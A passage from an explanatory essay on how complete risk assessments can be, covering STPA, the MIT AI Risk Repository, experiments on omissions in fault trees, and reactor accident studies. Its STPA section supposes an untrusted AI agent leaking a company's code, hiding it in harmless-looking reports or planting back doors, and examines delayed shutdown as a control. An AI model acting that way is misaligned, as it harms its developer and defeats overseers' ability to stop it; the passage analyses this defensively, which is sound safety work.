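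The method's website, PRA for AI, lists further weaknesses, including cost, subjective probabilities, unforeseen risks and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to given examples. An index of sixty aspects could therefore narrow an assessor's thinking as well as widen it. In 2025 the tool for applying the method was an early version in its first user tests, and its developers had not yet published case studies. They rated their method "high" for breadth and all the rival methods "medium" or "low", but this was their own judgement. The paper shows that the search is orderly but does not show that it helps assessors find more hazards.

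### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, and its standard handbook is by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. An engineer who uses it looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and doesn't assume that an accident begins with a broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that this matters for AI because conditions may produce an unsafe command and a loss even when every component works properly. Suppose the hospital's monitoring program correctly reports an intruder, and the technician correctly follows a rule that only the director may disconnect the servers. If the director is on a plane, the intruder has three more hours even though nothing has failed.

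The method has four stages. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies them to an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Mylius first lists the losses the company wants to avoid, such as the theft of its code, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a "hazard" is a dangerous state of the whole system, such as the agent sending code to outsiders, and not a capability of the model. He then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information the controllers get back. In the third stage, he examines each command in the diagram, such as the developers' order to shut the agent down, for four ways in which it could be unsafe.

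| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The developers leave the agent running while code leaks |
| Someone gives it and causes harm | They shut the agent down although nothing has leaked |
| Wrong time or order | They delay the shutdown after an attempted leak |
| Wrong duration | They keep the agent off long after they have dealt with the leak |

In the fourth stage, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. The developers might be late because the alert came at night, they had seen fifty false alarms that month, or a shutdown would ruin a week of experiments. Each cause suggests a requirement, such as always having someone on duty with the authority to stop the agent. Goemans and colleagues worried about a similar delay when a developer has to withdraw a profitable model.

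Mylius links the late shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards in his example. A faster shutdown would therefore help whether the agent sends the code openly, hides it in a harmless-looking report, or plants a back door for later. The analyst can find this weakness without predicting which method the agent would use.

Other researchers have applied STPA to the wider problem of losing control of AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the requirement that safeguards always match the abilities and autonomy of the model in use. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A list of component failures could easily miss this danger, because safeguards that still work as designed may no longer be enough when a company replaces a product's model with a more capable one. The requirement is hard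 to meet because capability tests show only the least a model can do.

STPA is complete only in a limited sense. An analyst with 24 commands in her diagram can answer all 96 questions and show that she skipped none. But she doesn't ask about a person, program or company missing from the diagram, or look for causes of a loss she never listed. Mylius assumes that someone has already identified the hazards, and he concentrates on one of six losses. His diagram also shows a simplified company, and he says a real one would need more controls.

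He concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, though he didn't run the two side by side. The best practical evidence he cites is a pilot study at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an ordinary software service. Fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but Google understood the service much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

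### A smaller claim

It is easier to argue that a risk assessment is complete when the system has a narrow job. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. General-purpose models usually lack such a description, and Khlaaf thinks this makes their risk intractable because they have too many possible uses. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that no standard procedure exists for a "generic" vehicle.

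She wants a separate assessment for each intended use. The assessor specifies the field of application, then considers how the people involved, the points of entry, legally protected characteristics and valuable assets might combine to produce a hazard. One of her examples is a program that classifies skin cancers. If its training images include too few patients with darker skin, it may label such a patient's cancer as benign. An assessor who asks how each protected characteristic interacts with the training data should find this problem, even if the program's average accuracy is excellent.

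Khlaaf's scheme has 17 fields of application, so fixing one reduces the number of combinations by a factor of 17. The assessor also then has to defend a narrower claim, which is easier to check than a claim to have considered everything the model might do. For example, a hospital can check whether the assessor considered every combination in the grid for a program that summarises scans for radiologists and cannot send messages.

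The smaller claim applies only while people stay within the limits. If doctors begin to use the scan program to choose drug doses, they need a new assessment. Criminals have no reason to respect the intended use. The approach is therefore better suited to a hospital or bank that controls how its staff use a model than to a developer that sells the model to the public for almost any purpose. Wisakanto and colleagues warn of a related abuse in safety cases, where assessors may leave out some risks by choosing a convenient context narrower than the real one. A regulator could guard against this by asking what physically or technically keeps the system inside its stated domain.

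Khlaaf also thinks fault trees don't suit AI. Hardware parts break at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails because of its design. Her objection applies mainly to calculating failure rates, so fault trees can still be used in a backward search like that of Wisakanto and colleagues. An assessor can use a tree to ask what must have happened before the records leaked, without assigning a rate to any branch.

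### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Khlaaf has little faith in catalogues of every possible harm, because they don't explain how a harm would arise in a particular system, how likely it is or how to look for it. The largest such catalogue in this field is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by merging other people's lists (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). They searched academic databases in April 2024 for documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks.

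| Stage | Number of documents |
|---|---|
| Unique records found | 17,288 |
| Records screened | 7,945 |
| Full texts read | 91 |
| Accepted from the original search | 43 |
| Accepted later on recommendation | 31 |
| Total in the March 2026 version | 74 |

The team used machine learning to decide when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant, and left 9,343 records unscreened. It also excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector or one category of risk. A detailed list of dangers in medical AI, for example, would not qualify.

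Recommendations supplied 40 of the repository's 74 documents, while the database search supplied 21 and following citations supplied 13. Experts recommended 9 of the original 43 documents, and all 31 later additions were recommendations. Recommendations make up so much of the repository partly because the field has grown quickly since the search. As a result, the newer contents depend on which documents people noticed and suggested.

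Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted most of them into 24 types, such as privacy violations, fraud and environmental harm. The documents mention 8 of the 24 types on average, with a range of 1 to 20. Only two documents (3%) mention AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could have interests that people should respect, and 7% mention multi-agent risks, in which several AI systems collude, come into conflict or set off a chain of failures.

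These figures count types of risk and don't measure how much of the expected damage a framework covers. When the repository launched in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough framework overlooked about 30% of the risks. The figure refers to types, so that framework might have covered 99% of the actual danger or 10%. In the hospital table of ten scenarios, a list of two covered 90% of the expected damage. Nobody can use the repository to do the same calculation for AI, because it contains no estimates of likelihood or severity. A low count also doesn't show that a type is unimportant, since the type may only be new or hard to study.

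### What the repository's growth shows

*MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024) reported that the average framework in the repository at launch mentioned 34% of the 23 types of risk the team then recognised, and the fullest mentioned 70%. In the 2026 version, the fullest document mentions 83% of the 24 types now recognised, but the average is still only 8, or 33%.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's total can count the same danger more than once, because the team copies the risks from each document and two documents can describe one danger in different words. The total would therefore rise even if every new document repeated an old one. *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories, or roughly 22 per framework, close to the average of 23 for the whole repository. This steady rate doesn't show that researchers are still discovering new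 risks as fast as before.

The number of types has grown only from 23 to 24, while the number of documents has grown from 43 to 74. This is some evidence that researchers have found the main headings. However, broad headings can cover almost any new risk. One of the 24, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", would include an ability that nobody has imagined yet.

A larger collection makes it less likely that the team has missed a rare type. If documents are independent and a certain share of them mention a given type, it is easy to calculate the chance that none of the collected documents mentions it.

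| Share of documents that mention the type | Chance that 43 documents all omit it | Chance that 74 documents all omit it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 3% | 27% | 10% |
| 1% | 65% | 48% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

For a type as rare as AI welfare, the catalogue's growth since 2024 reduced the chance of an omission from about 27% to 10%. For a type that appears in 1% of documents, the chance is still close to even. These figures are optimistic, because people who write risk lists read each other's work and tend to repeat the same items. The last row will stay at 100% however many documents the team adds, because a merged catalogue can correct one author's oversight but not one that all the authors share.

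### The missing scanner company

The fault tree and event tree for the hospital had no branch for criminals who enter through the company that maintains the scanners. The repository's heading for cyberattacks covers this route, but a manager could tick it without thinking of the company. An assessor who uses the index of Wisakanto and colleagues would reach "access control" and have to ask who can get into the hospital's systems. With STPA, she would have to include whoever controls the scanners in her diagram. Under Khlaaf's proposal, she would have to decide whether outside maintenance is part of the operating domain.

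Each of these three searches gives her a good chance of finding the route, as long as somebody she consults knows that the company connects remotely. Structured searches seem to work best at bringing out what people already know but would not have thought to mention, which Wisakanto and colleagues call "unknown knowns". They help much less with a danger that nobody involved understands.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds the choice of risks in existing overviews "fairly subjective" and describes each risk by seven features, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, and whether one AI system is involved or several. The options for the seven features allow 192 combinations. Comparing scenarios by these features is a quick way to test a short list for variety. In all nine of Murray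 and colleagues' cyberattack scenarios, people intend the harm and the AI helps by doing its task well. That is reasonable for a study of criminal misuse, but a reader interested in AI risk in general can see that the list has no accidents.

Merged catalogues are most useful as a common vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens, so two companies could both report on privacy but examine different things. The repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how MIT researchers worked with CSET to sort more than 1,000 AI governance documents by a shared set of risks and other categories. A regulator can use such a map to see which risks the rules omit.

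None of these efforts provides everything an assessor needs to compare total risk with a limit.

| Approach | Probabilities | Causal detail | What it can claim to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI | Rough bands, largely from judgement | Step-by-step pathways that the assessor selects | Every upper heading in the index |
| STPA | None | Reasons for each unsafe command | Every command in the diagram |
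| Assessment within an operating domain | Method left open | Trigger and effects of each hazard | Every combination inside the stated domain |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | None | Only who or what causes the risk, whether on purpose, and when | Every document the team found and accepted |

The entries in the last column are all finite, so an outsider can check them, which makes these approaches useful even to a developer who prefers a short list. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 types as a checklist in design reviews. For each type, the developer could say whether it tested for the risk, rejected it for a stated reason, or never considered it. Most of the companies Stelling and colleagues graded give little or no explanation of what they leave out, so even a page of such answers would give critics something specific to dispute.

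## Experiments on what people leave out of lists

An index or a diagram can help an assessor remember the company that maintains the hospital's scanners, but she still has to judge how much risk her final list leaves out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people make this judgment, using cases involving cars, patients and lost hunters. Security researchers have run related tests on software.

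### A car that will not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the best-known experiment, in which college students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. All the students were told that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and were asked to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

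Students who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share to "other". The 93 students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "other" and a total of 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. Students who saw a tree without these three branches should therefore have given about 47% to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports what they gave instead, along with the answers of professional mechanics.

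| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share that would match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues called them almost as insensitive as lay people. The figures suggest they did slightly better than that. Students who saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief moved only about 16% of the missing share to "other", while the mechanics moved about 41%. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

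The last column of the table tests only whether the answers were consistent, because nobody checked them against real breakdowns. With the full tree, students attributed 26% of failures to the battery and mechanics attributed 41%. Students given only the battery, fuel and engine branches attributed 43%, so the shorter tree happened to bring their estimate closer to the mechanics'.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower estimate of the car's overall chance of failing. A regulator who reads a short list of AI scenarios may likewise underestimate the total risk, even if the report has a row for everything else.

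Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, but adding detail under the existing branches made little difference. Splitting the email row of the hospital table would probably make readers worry more about emails, even though the table's coverage would not change.

### Why "other" stays too small

The obvious explanation for why "other" stays small is that people forget causes the tree doesn't show. They may also be unsure where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a worn spark plug but sees no ignition branch may file it under "engine", which keeps "other" small even though they forgot nothing. People may also trust the tree, assuming that whoever drew it included anything important.

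Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested the three explanations separately by varying how credible the tree's source seemed, recording which causes people came up with, and examining how people sorted causes into branches. Memory was a broad problem because some causes came to mind much more easily than others. Ambiguity that a tree's designers couldn't remove added to the error. Trust explained none of the error, although participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

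These causes call for different remedies. If an assessor files an attack through a supplier under "deceptive email" because it began with such an email, clearer definitions will help. If nobody in the room thinks of suppliers, clearer definitions won't help, and a checklist or a person with different experience is more useful.

Asking people for more causes of failure can make them think fewer are missing. In an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had produced more reasons for failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had produced fewer. The longer task felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes were left. In further experiments, this happened mainly among people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. They were also less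 biased when branches were missing, though they still adjusted too little. Novices who struggle to think of more risks in a brainstorming session may therefore become too confident that their list is nearly complete.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so one event can get two different probabilities under two descriptions. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare a hypothesis A with its alternative B, the probability they give to A is

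P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is the support. A description that names specific possibilities usually has more support than one that puts them under a single label. Naming a possibility reminds people of it or makes it more prominent.

Suppose an expert judges whether an attacker entered the hospital by email or in any other way, and both descriptions have a support of 4. She gives email a probability of 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. Now the assessor replaces "any other way" with "an unpatched server, a supplier, a bribed employee or any other way", and its support rises to 8. Her probability for email falls to 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, although she has learned nothing new about the attack.

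Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found effects of this size among doctors. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave an average of 50% to "none of the above". Those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. Doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

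People make the reverse error when they judge one named possibility at a time. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
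| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the sum should be 100%. All four groups also gave higher figures than the medical literature. When the team asked medical students only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People therefore give too little weight to alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply inflating whatever they are asked about.

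An AI developer that gives each pathway to a separate team could get the same inflation, so its estimate of the risk from listed pathways might no longer be a lower bound on the total risk. The developer may overrate the pathways it studied and underrate the ones it didn't. These errors might cancel in the total, but both would push money and staff towards pathways already on the list.

The wording of a list can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with fever and a headache who was taking steroids for lupus, an immune disease. One version said that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. The other named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. Both versions said that the list was incomplete. Of the students who read the short version, 20% favored a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

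Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts exceeded their estimate for the whole by a smaller margin when they estimated frequencies rather than probabilities. It may therefore help to ask how many of 1,000 hospitals would lose their records in a year, rather than how probable a loss is at one hospital. Asking for frequencies doesn't stop people from overlooking what a list leaves out, since the students with the shortened trees did so even though they were estimating failures out of 100.

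### Dramatic dangers

People overestimate some named dangers relative to others. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged the frequency of 41 causes of death. Participants thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. They also judged accidents to be as deadly as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many people.

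Newspapers had a similar bias. Two American papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. The correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported was about 0.7. Coverage may have shaped the estimates, or editors may have printed what readers already worried about.

Discussion alone can make a remote danger seem likely. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA publicly raised the possibility that laboratories might release dangerous new organisms. According to Slovic and colleagues, the scientists soon regretted it, because people debating the dangers forgot that they were hypothetical. Developers who write vivid scenarios about AI-made pathogens have the same problem. Readers may remember the story better than its stated probability, and may pay less attention to a dull pathway such as false invoices than its losses warrant.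 An assessor therefore needs a reason other than vividness to rank a scenario first, though vividness is not evidence that the scenario is unlikely.

### Examples that lower the estimate

Naming examples doesn't always raise a probability estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) reported that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered the estimate. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". Support theory in its original form cannot explain the lower estimates. Sloman and colleagues think that people focus on the examples they are given, so atypical examples displace the common causes they would otherwise have thought of.

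The variety of the examples in a list also affects probability estimates. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Both phrases cover every city in Europe. Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, the more varied examples produced higher estimates overall. In the pilot experiment, estimates for a description with no examples fell between the two. One possible reason is that Warsaw and Budapest bring Prague to mind anyway, whereas Helsinki might make people think of Stockholm.

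An assessor who adds a row for "other" scenarios should therefore choose its examples with care. Experts could give a lower estimate for "other, such as a self-spreading AI program in self-driving cars" than for "other" alone, because the example is strange. Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios all involve people who intend harm, so after reading them an expert may think of more crimes and forget accidents when asked about everything else. The participants in these experiments were not judging AI, but the precaution takes almost no effort.

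### Lost hunters

Search-and-rescue is one of the few professions that routinely estimate the probability that the answer lies outside the options listed. Planners divide a search area into segments, give each a probability, and give the remainder to the "rest of the world", which is everywhere outside the area. When they search a segment and find nobody, they update the probabilities using Bayes' theorem. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, notes that long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person has left the search area and the planners were slow to look outside it.

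A low starting figure can cause this delay. Suppose each sweep has a 50% chance of finding a person who is inside the search area. If the planners initially put the probability that the person is in the rest of the world at 20%, two failed sweeps raise it to 50%. If they start at 5%, it takes five failed sweeps to reach at least 50%. Similarly, an AI developer that starts with a low probability for unlisted pathways runs repeated tests on the listed ones, finds nothing, and takes a long time to suspect that the danger is elsewhere.

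Hill gave a map and a story about a missing deer hunter to 32 men with an average of 13.5 years in search and rescue. Each man first estimated the probability that the hunter was inside the search area and the probability that he was outside it. Half of the men then assessed five segments of the area, while the other half assessed five ways the hunter could have left it. Afterwards, all of them estimated the two probabilities again. The average probability that the hunter was outside the area rose from 19% to 22% among the men who had considered how he could have left, and fell from 16% to 14% among those who had considered the segments.

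The difference is statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised the figure for the hypothesis they had just considered in detail. Most planners gave the separate parts a higher total than they had given the whole, and experience did not seem to prevent this inconsistency. Many then left their overall estimate unchanged, so asking experts to imagine a few unlisted routes may change the final number less than the medical studies suggest. Hill's planners also worked on a bounded map where the exits were easy to point out, an advantage that no assessor of a frontier model has.

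### Counting the threats that analysts miss

Security researchers can ask analysts to list threats and then score the lists. Many such studies use STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding threats to software. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system and ask which of the six could occur at each point.

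In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 computer science students in the last year of their master's degree apply the technique. Researchers score such work by precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that are listed. If a system has 20 real threats and a student lists 8 of them plus 2 false ones, her precision is 80% and her recall is 40%.

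Recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the real threats. An expert can judge a student's ten entries one by one, but can't count the omissions without knowing what the student should have listed. A later experiment, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), compared teams that analyzed a home monitoring system element by element with teams that analyzed it interaction by interaction. It measured precision and valid threats per hour, but not recall. Such a study can show which method wastes less time on false threats, but a method could score well on both measures and still miss the worst threat.

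When there is no expert's reference list, comparing two teams' lists gives some idea of what each one left out. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with co-authors from the car industry, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats.

| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
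| Threats with too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct high-priority threats | 4 | 8 |

Neither team listed a clearly false threat. The STRIDE team wrote the longer list but included only four of the eight high-priority threats that the other team found. Only one team used each method, though, so the difference could come from the people rather than the methods.

The overlap between two lists can even give an estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

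estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

If one team lists 20 AI pathways, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have named 25 between them, so about five are missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. For the eight high-priority car threats, it gives 4 × 8 ÷ 4 = 8, which implies that none are missing. That is hard to believe. When teams know the same famous threats, their lists overlap heavily and look more complete than they are. The formula also estimates only the number of pathways, but the assessor needs to know how much risk they carry.

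All these scores understate how much people leave out, because a threat that neither the analysts nor whoever wrote the reference list thought of doesn't count as missed. If the system with 20 known threats really has 30, the student who found 8 has a recall of 27%, not 40%.

### Language models as hazard finders

A language model can lengthen a hazard list in seconds, so length is a poor measure of how much it helps. A useful test would give a model to some teams and not others, remove duplicates and false entries from their lists, and score the lists against hazards that the model could not have read about. Those hazards must be new to the model because one trained on published risk lists may repeat their entries and omissions.

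*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) has a narrower focus. It uses STRIDE to measure how correctly people validate threats that someone has already identified, and whether diagrams and language models help them. It is a registered report, so the researchers published their plan before collecting data. Good results would show that a language model can help remove false entries from a list, which is useful when a brainstorm produces hundreds, but would provide little evidence about missing entries.

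The Zero Energy tests, in which two OpenAI models got into a network by routes that nobody had planted, are more encouraging, because a break-in objectively shows that a route works. A developer could use such models to look for routes missing from its own list, but nobody can safely check a proposed route to a pandemic or a loss of control by carrying it out.

### From cars to frontier models

The fault-tree results suggest caution about any leak term that comes from a panel of experts who have just studied the list. In the example with three pathways, the combined yearly risk is 3.5% and the limit is 5%. If the panel puts the leak at 1%, the total is about 4.4% and the system passes. In the car experiment, mechanics would have had to make "other" about twice as large to match the full tree, and students shown the same branches would have had to make it 3.3 times as large. Multiplying the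 panel's leak by either figure would push the total over the limit, but these ratios come from an experiment about cars and can't serve as a general correction.

The order of the questions matters too. If experts estimate total damage directly, as SaferAI's critics want, those who have spent weeks on nine scenarios will probably underestimate the damage from everything else, making the list's coverage look too high. It would be safer to ask for the total first, or to ask people who haven't seen the list.

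AI assessors may do better than the students because they work for months, consult specialists and can use an index, while the students had a short task and little at stake. But a car has a limited number of parts, and mechanics learn from the cars that customers bring in. Assessors of frontier models get no such steady feedback on the most severe harms, so experience may improve their judgement less than it improves that of mechanics.

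Experts can also be wrong together. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Because they were all judging the same embankment, the same mistaken assumption could explain all seven misses.

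A developer could repeat the car experiment with its own panel of experts. It would show half of them the full list of pathways and the other half a list with several removed, then compare how much risk each group assigns to "other". The comparison would show how much the panel's estimate of unlisted risk depends on the list it was shown, though it wouldn't identify any missing pathways.

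## What reactor accidents showed about scenario lists

The psychologists who removed branches from a fault tree could compare people's answers only with one another. In 1975 a US government team published a list of ways a nuclear reactor core could melt, with a probability for each. Reactors have run for decades since, so this list can be compared with real events.

The list appeared in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about 60 people on the study for three years. The work began under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and finished under the NRC, its successor as regulator. Earlier attempts to calculate the odds had failed. Bartel's (2016) short history for the NRC, *WASH-1400*, describes a 1960s contractor whose estimates for a catastrophic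 accident ranged from 1 in 100 million a year down to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC didn't believe the estimates and attributed the error to common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts that the analyst has treated as independent.

### Thousands of paths to a melted core

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it melts if cooling fails for long enough. Rasmussen's team studied two broad triggers: a leak that drains the cooling water, and a "transient", which is any disturbance that requires a shutdown, such as a power cut. They drew an event tree for each trigger and used fault trees to estimate each safety system's chance of failure from data on pumps, valves and human mistakes. The team had planned to use fault trees alone, but found them poor at describing how safety systems affect one another.

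The team screened thousands of paths through these trees, kept those that accounted for most of the risk and added up their probabilities. They then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population data.

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 10 early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
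| At least 1,000 early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

According to the executive summary, the last figure matched the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in a US city, and the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

The team admitted that there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every important sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total risk much. Their best reason was that they had located all the significant radioactive material in a plant and that a large release required melted fuel, so every dangerous sequence had to include the fuel melting.

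They also excluded sabotage from the totals because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability. They analysed only two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, before extending the results to 100 plants.

### The Lewis committee

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty and comprehensiveness. The NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Hal Lewis, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the study a substantial advance and the most complete single picture of accident probabilities then available. The reviewers thought the combination of event trees and fault trees was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more.

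They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain the error bands were too narrow. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

One example Lewis and colleagues gave was the chance that three neighbouring control rods fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred makes the other two rods fail as well, all three fail once in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times as high.

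The group accepted that no set of trees can include everything, and asked instead whether analysts could show that the omissions were small. It counted a missing sequence as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, so the test was whether the list accounted for more than half of the total. Nobody had found a missing sequence of that size in the three years since publication, but some members had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the total by a small number, though not by ten. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could justify such confidence for such a complex machine.

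Outside criticism is one of the few ways to find a missing scenario, and the study had used it badly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s account of the review, the staff had ignored or evaded some cogent comments, and the report was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a post on the NRC's blog, calls this a public humiliation from which only a major accident rescued the study.

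### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps in the secondary cooling system failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps didn't deliver water either, because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps needed to cool the core. Part of the core melted, but the fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and the public received little radiation.

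| Part of the accident | Treatment in the 1975 study |
|---|---|
| A small leak leads to core damage | Included, as an important class of accident |
| Human error contributes | Included, as an important class of cause |
| Operators misread an instrument and turn off pumps they need | Not included |
| The plant has a Babcock & Wilcox reactor | Not included; Surry had a Westinghouse design |
| The containment building holds back most of the radioactivity | Included, as a likely outcome |

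Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which drain a reactor's coolant quickly. In 1975, Rasmussen's team found that small leaks contributed more to the risk, because they were more frequent and needed different pumps and more action from the operators. Although the team's model was incomplete, it identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island four years later.

Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis committee, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence. His claim is defensible if "small leak with operator error" counts as one sequence. But an engineer who knew only that heading would not have known to fix the misleading valve indicator or to train operators for a stuck valve. The NRC could tell from the broad class where to look, but someone still had to work out the specific scenario.

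The NRC made little use of the finding. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues warned that neither its research nor its regulation adequately reflected the importance of transients, small leaks and human error. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reviewed eight investigations of the accident. Its *Three Mile Island* reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

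### Fukushima

The 1975 study also identified station blackout, the loss of both outside power and backup generators, as an important way a reactor core could melt. The NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. In 2011, a station blackout in Japan caused three cores to melt.

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Emergency generators kept the cooling systems running until the tsunami arrived. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, but this one reached about 14 metres and flooded generators, electrical panels and seawater pumps at once. TEPCO staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but the company asked for further study and had not built new defences when the tsunami struck.

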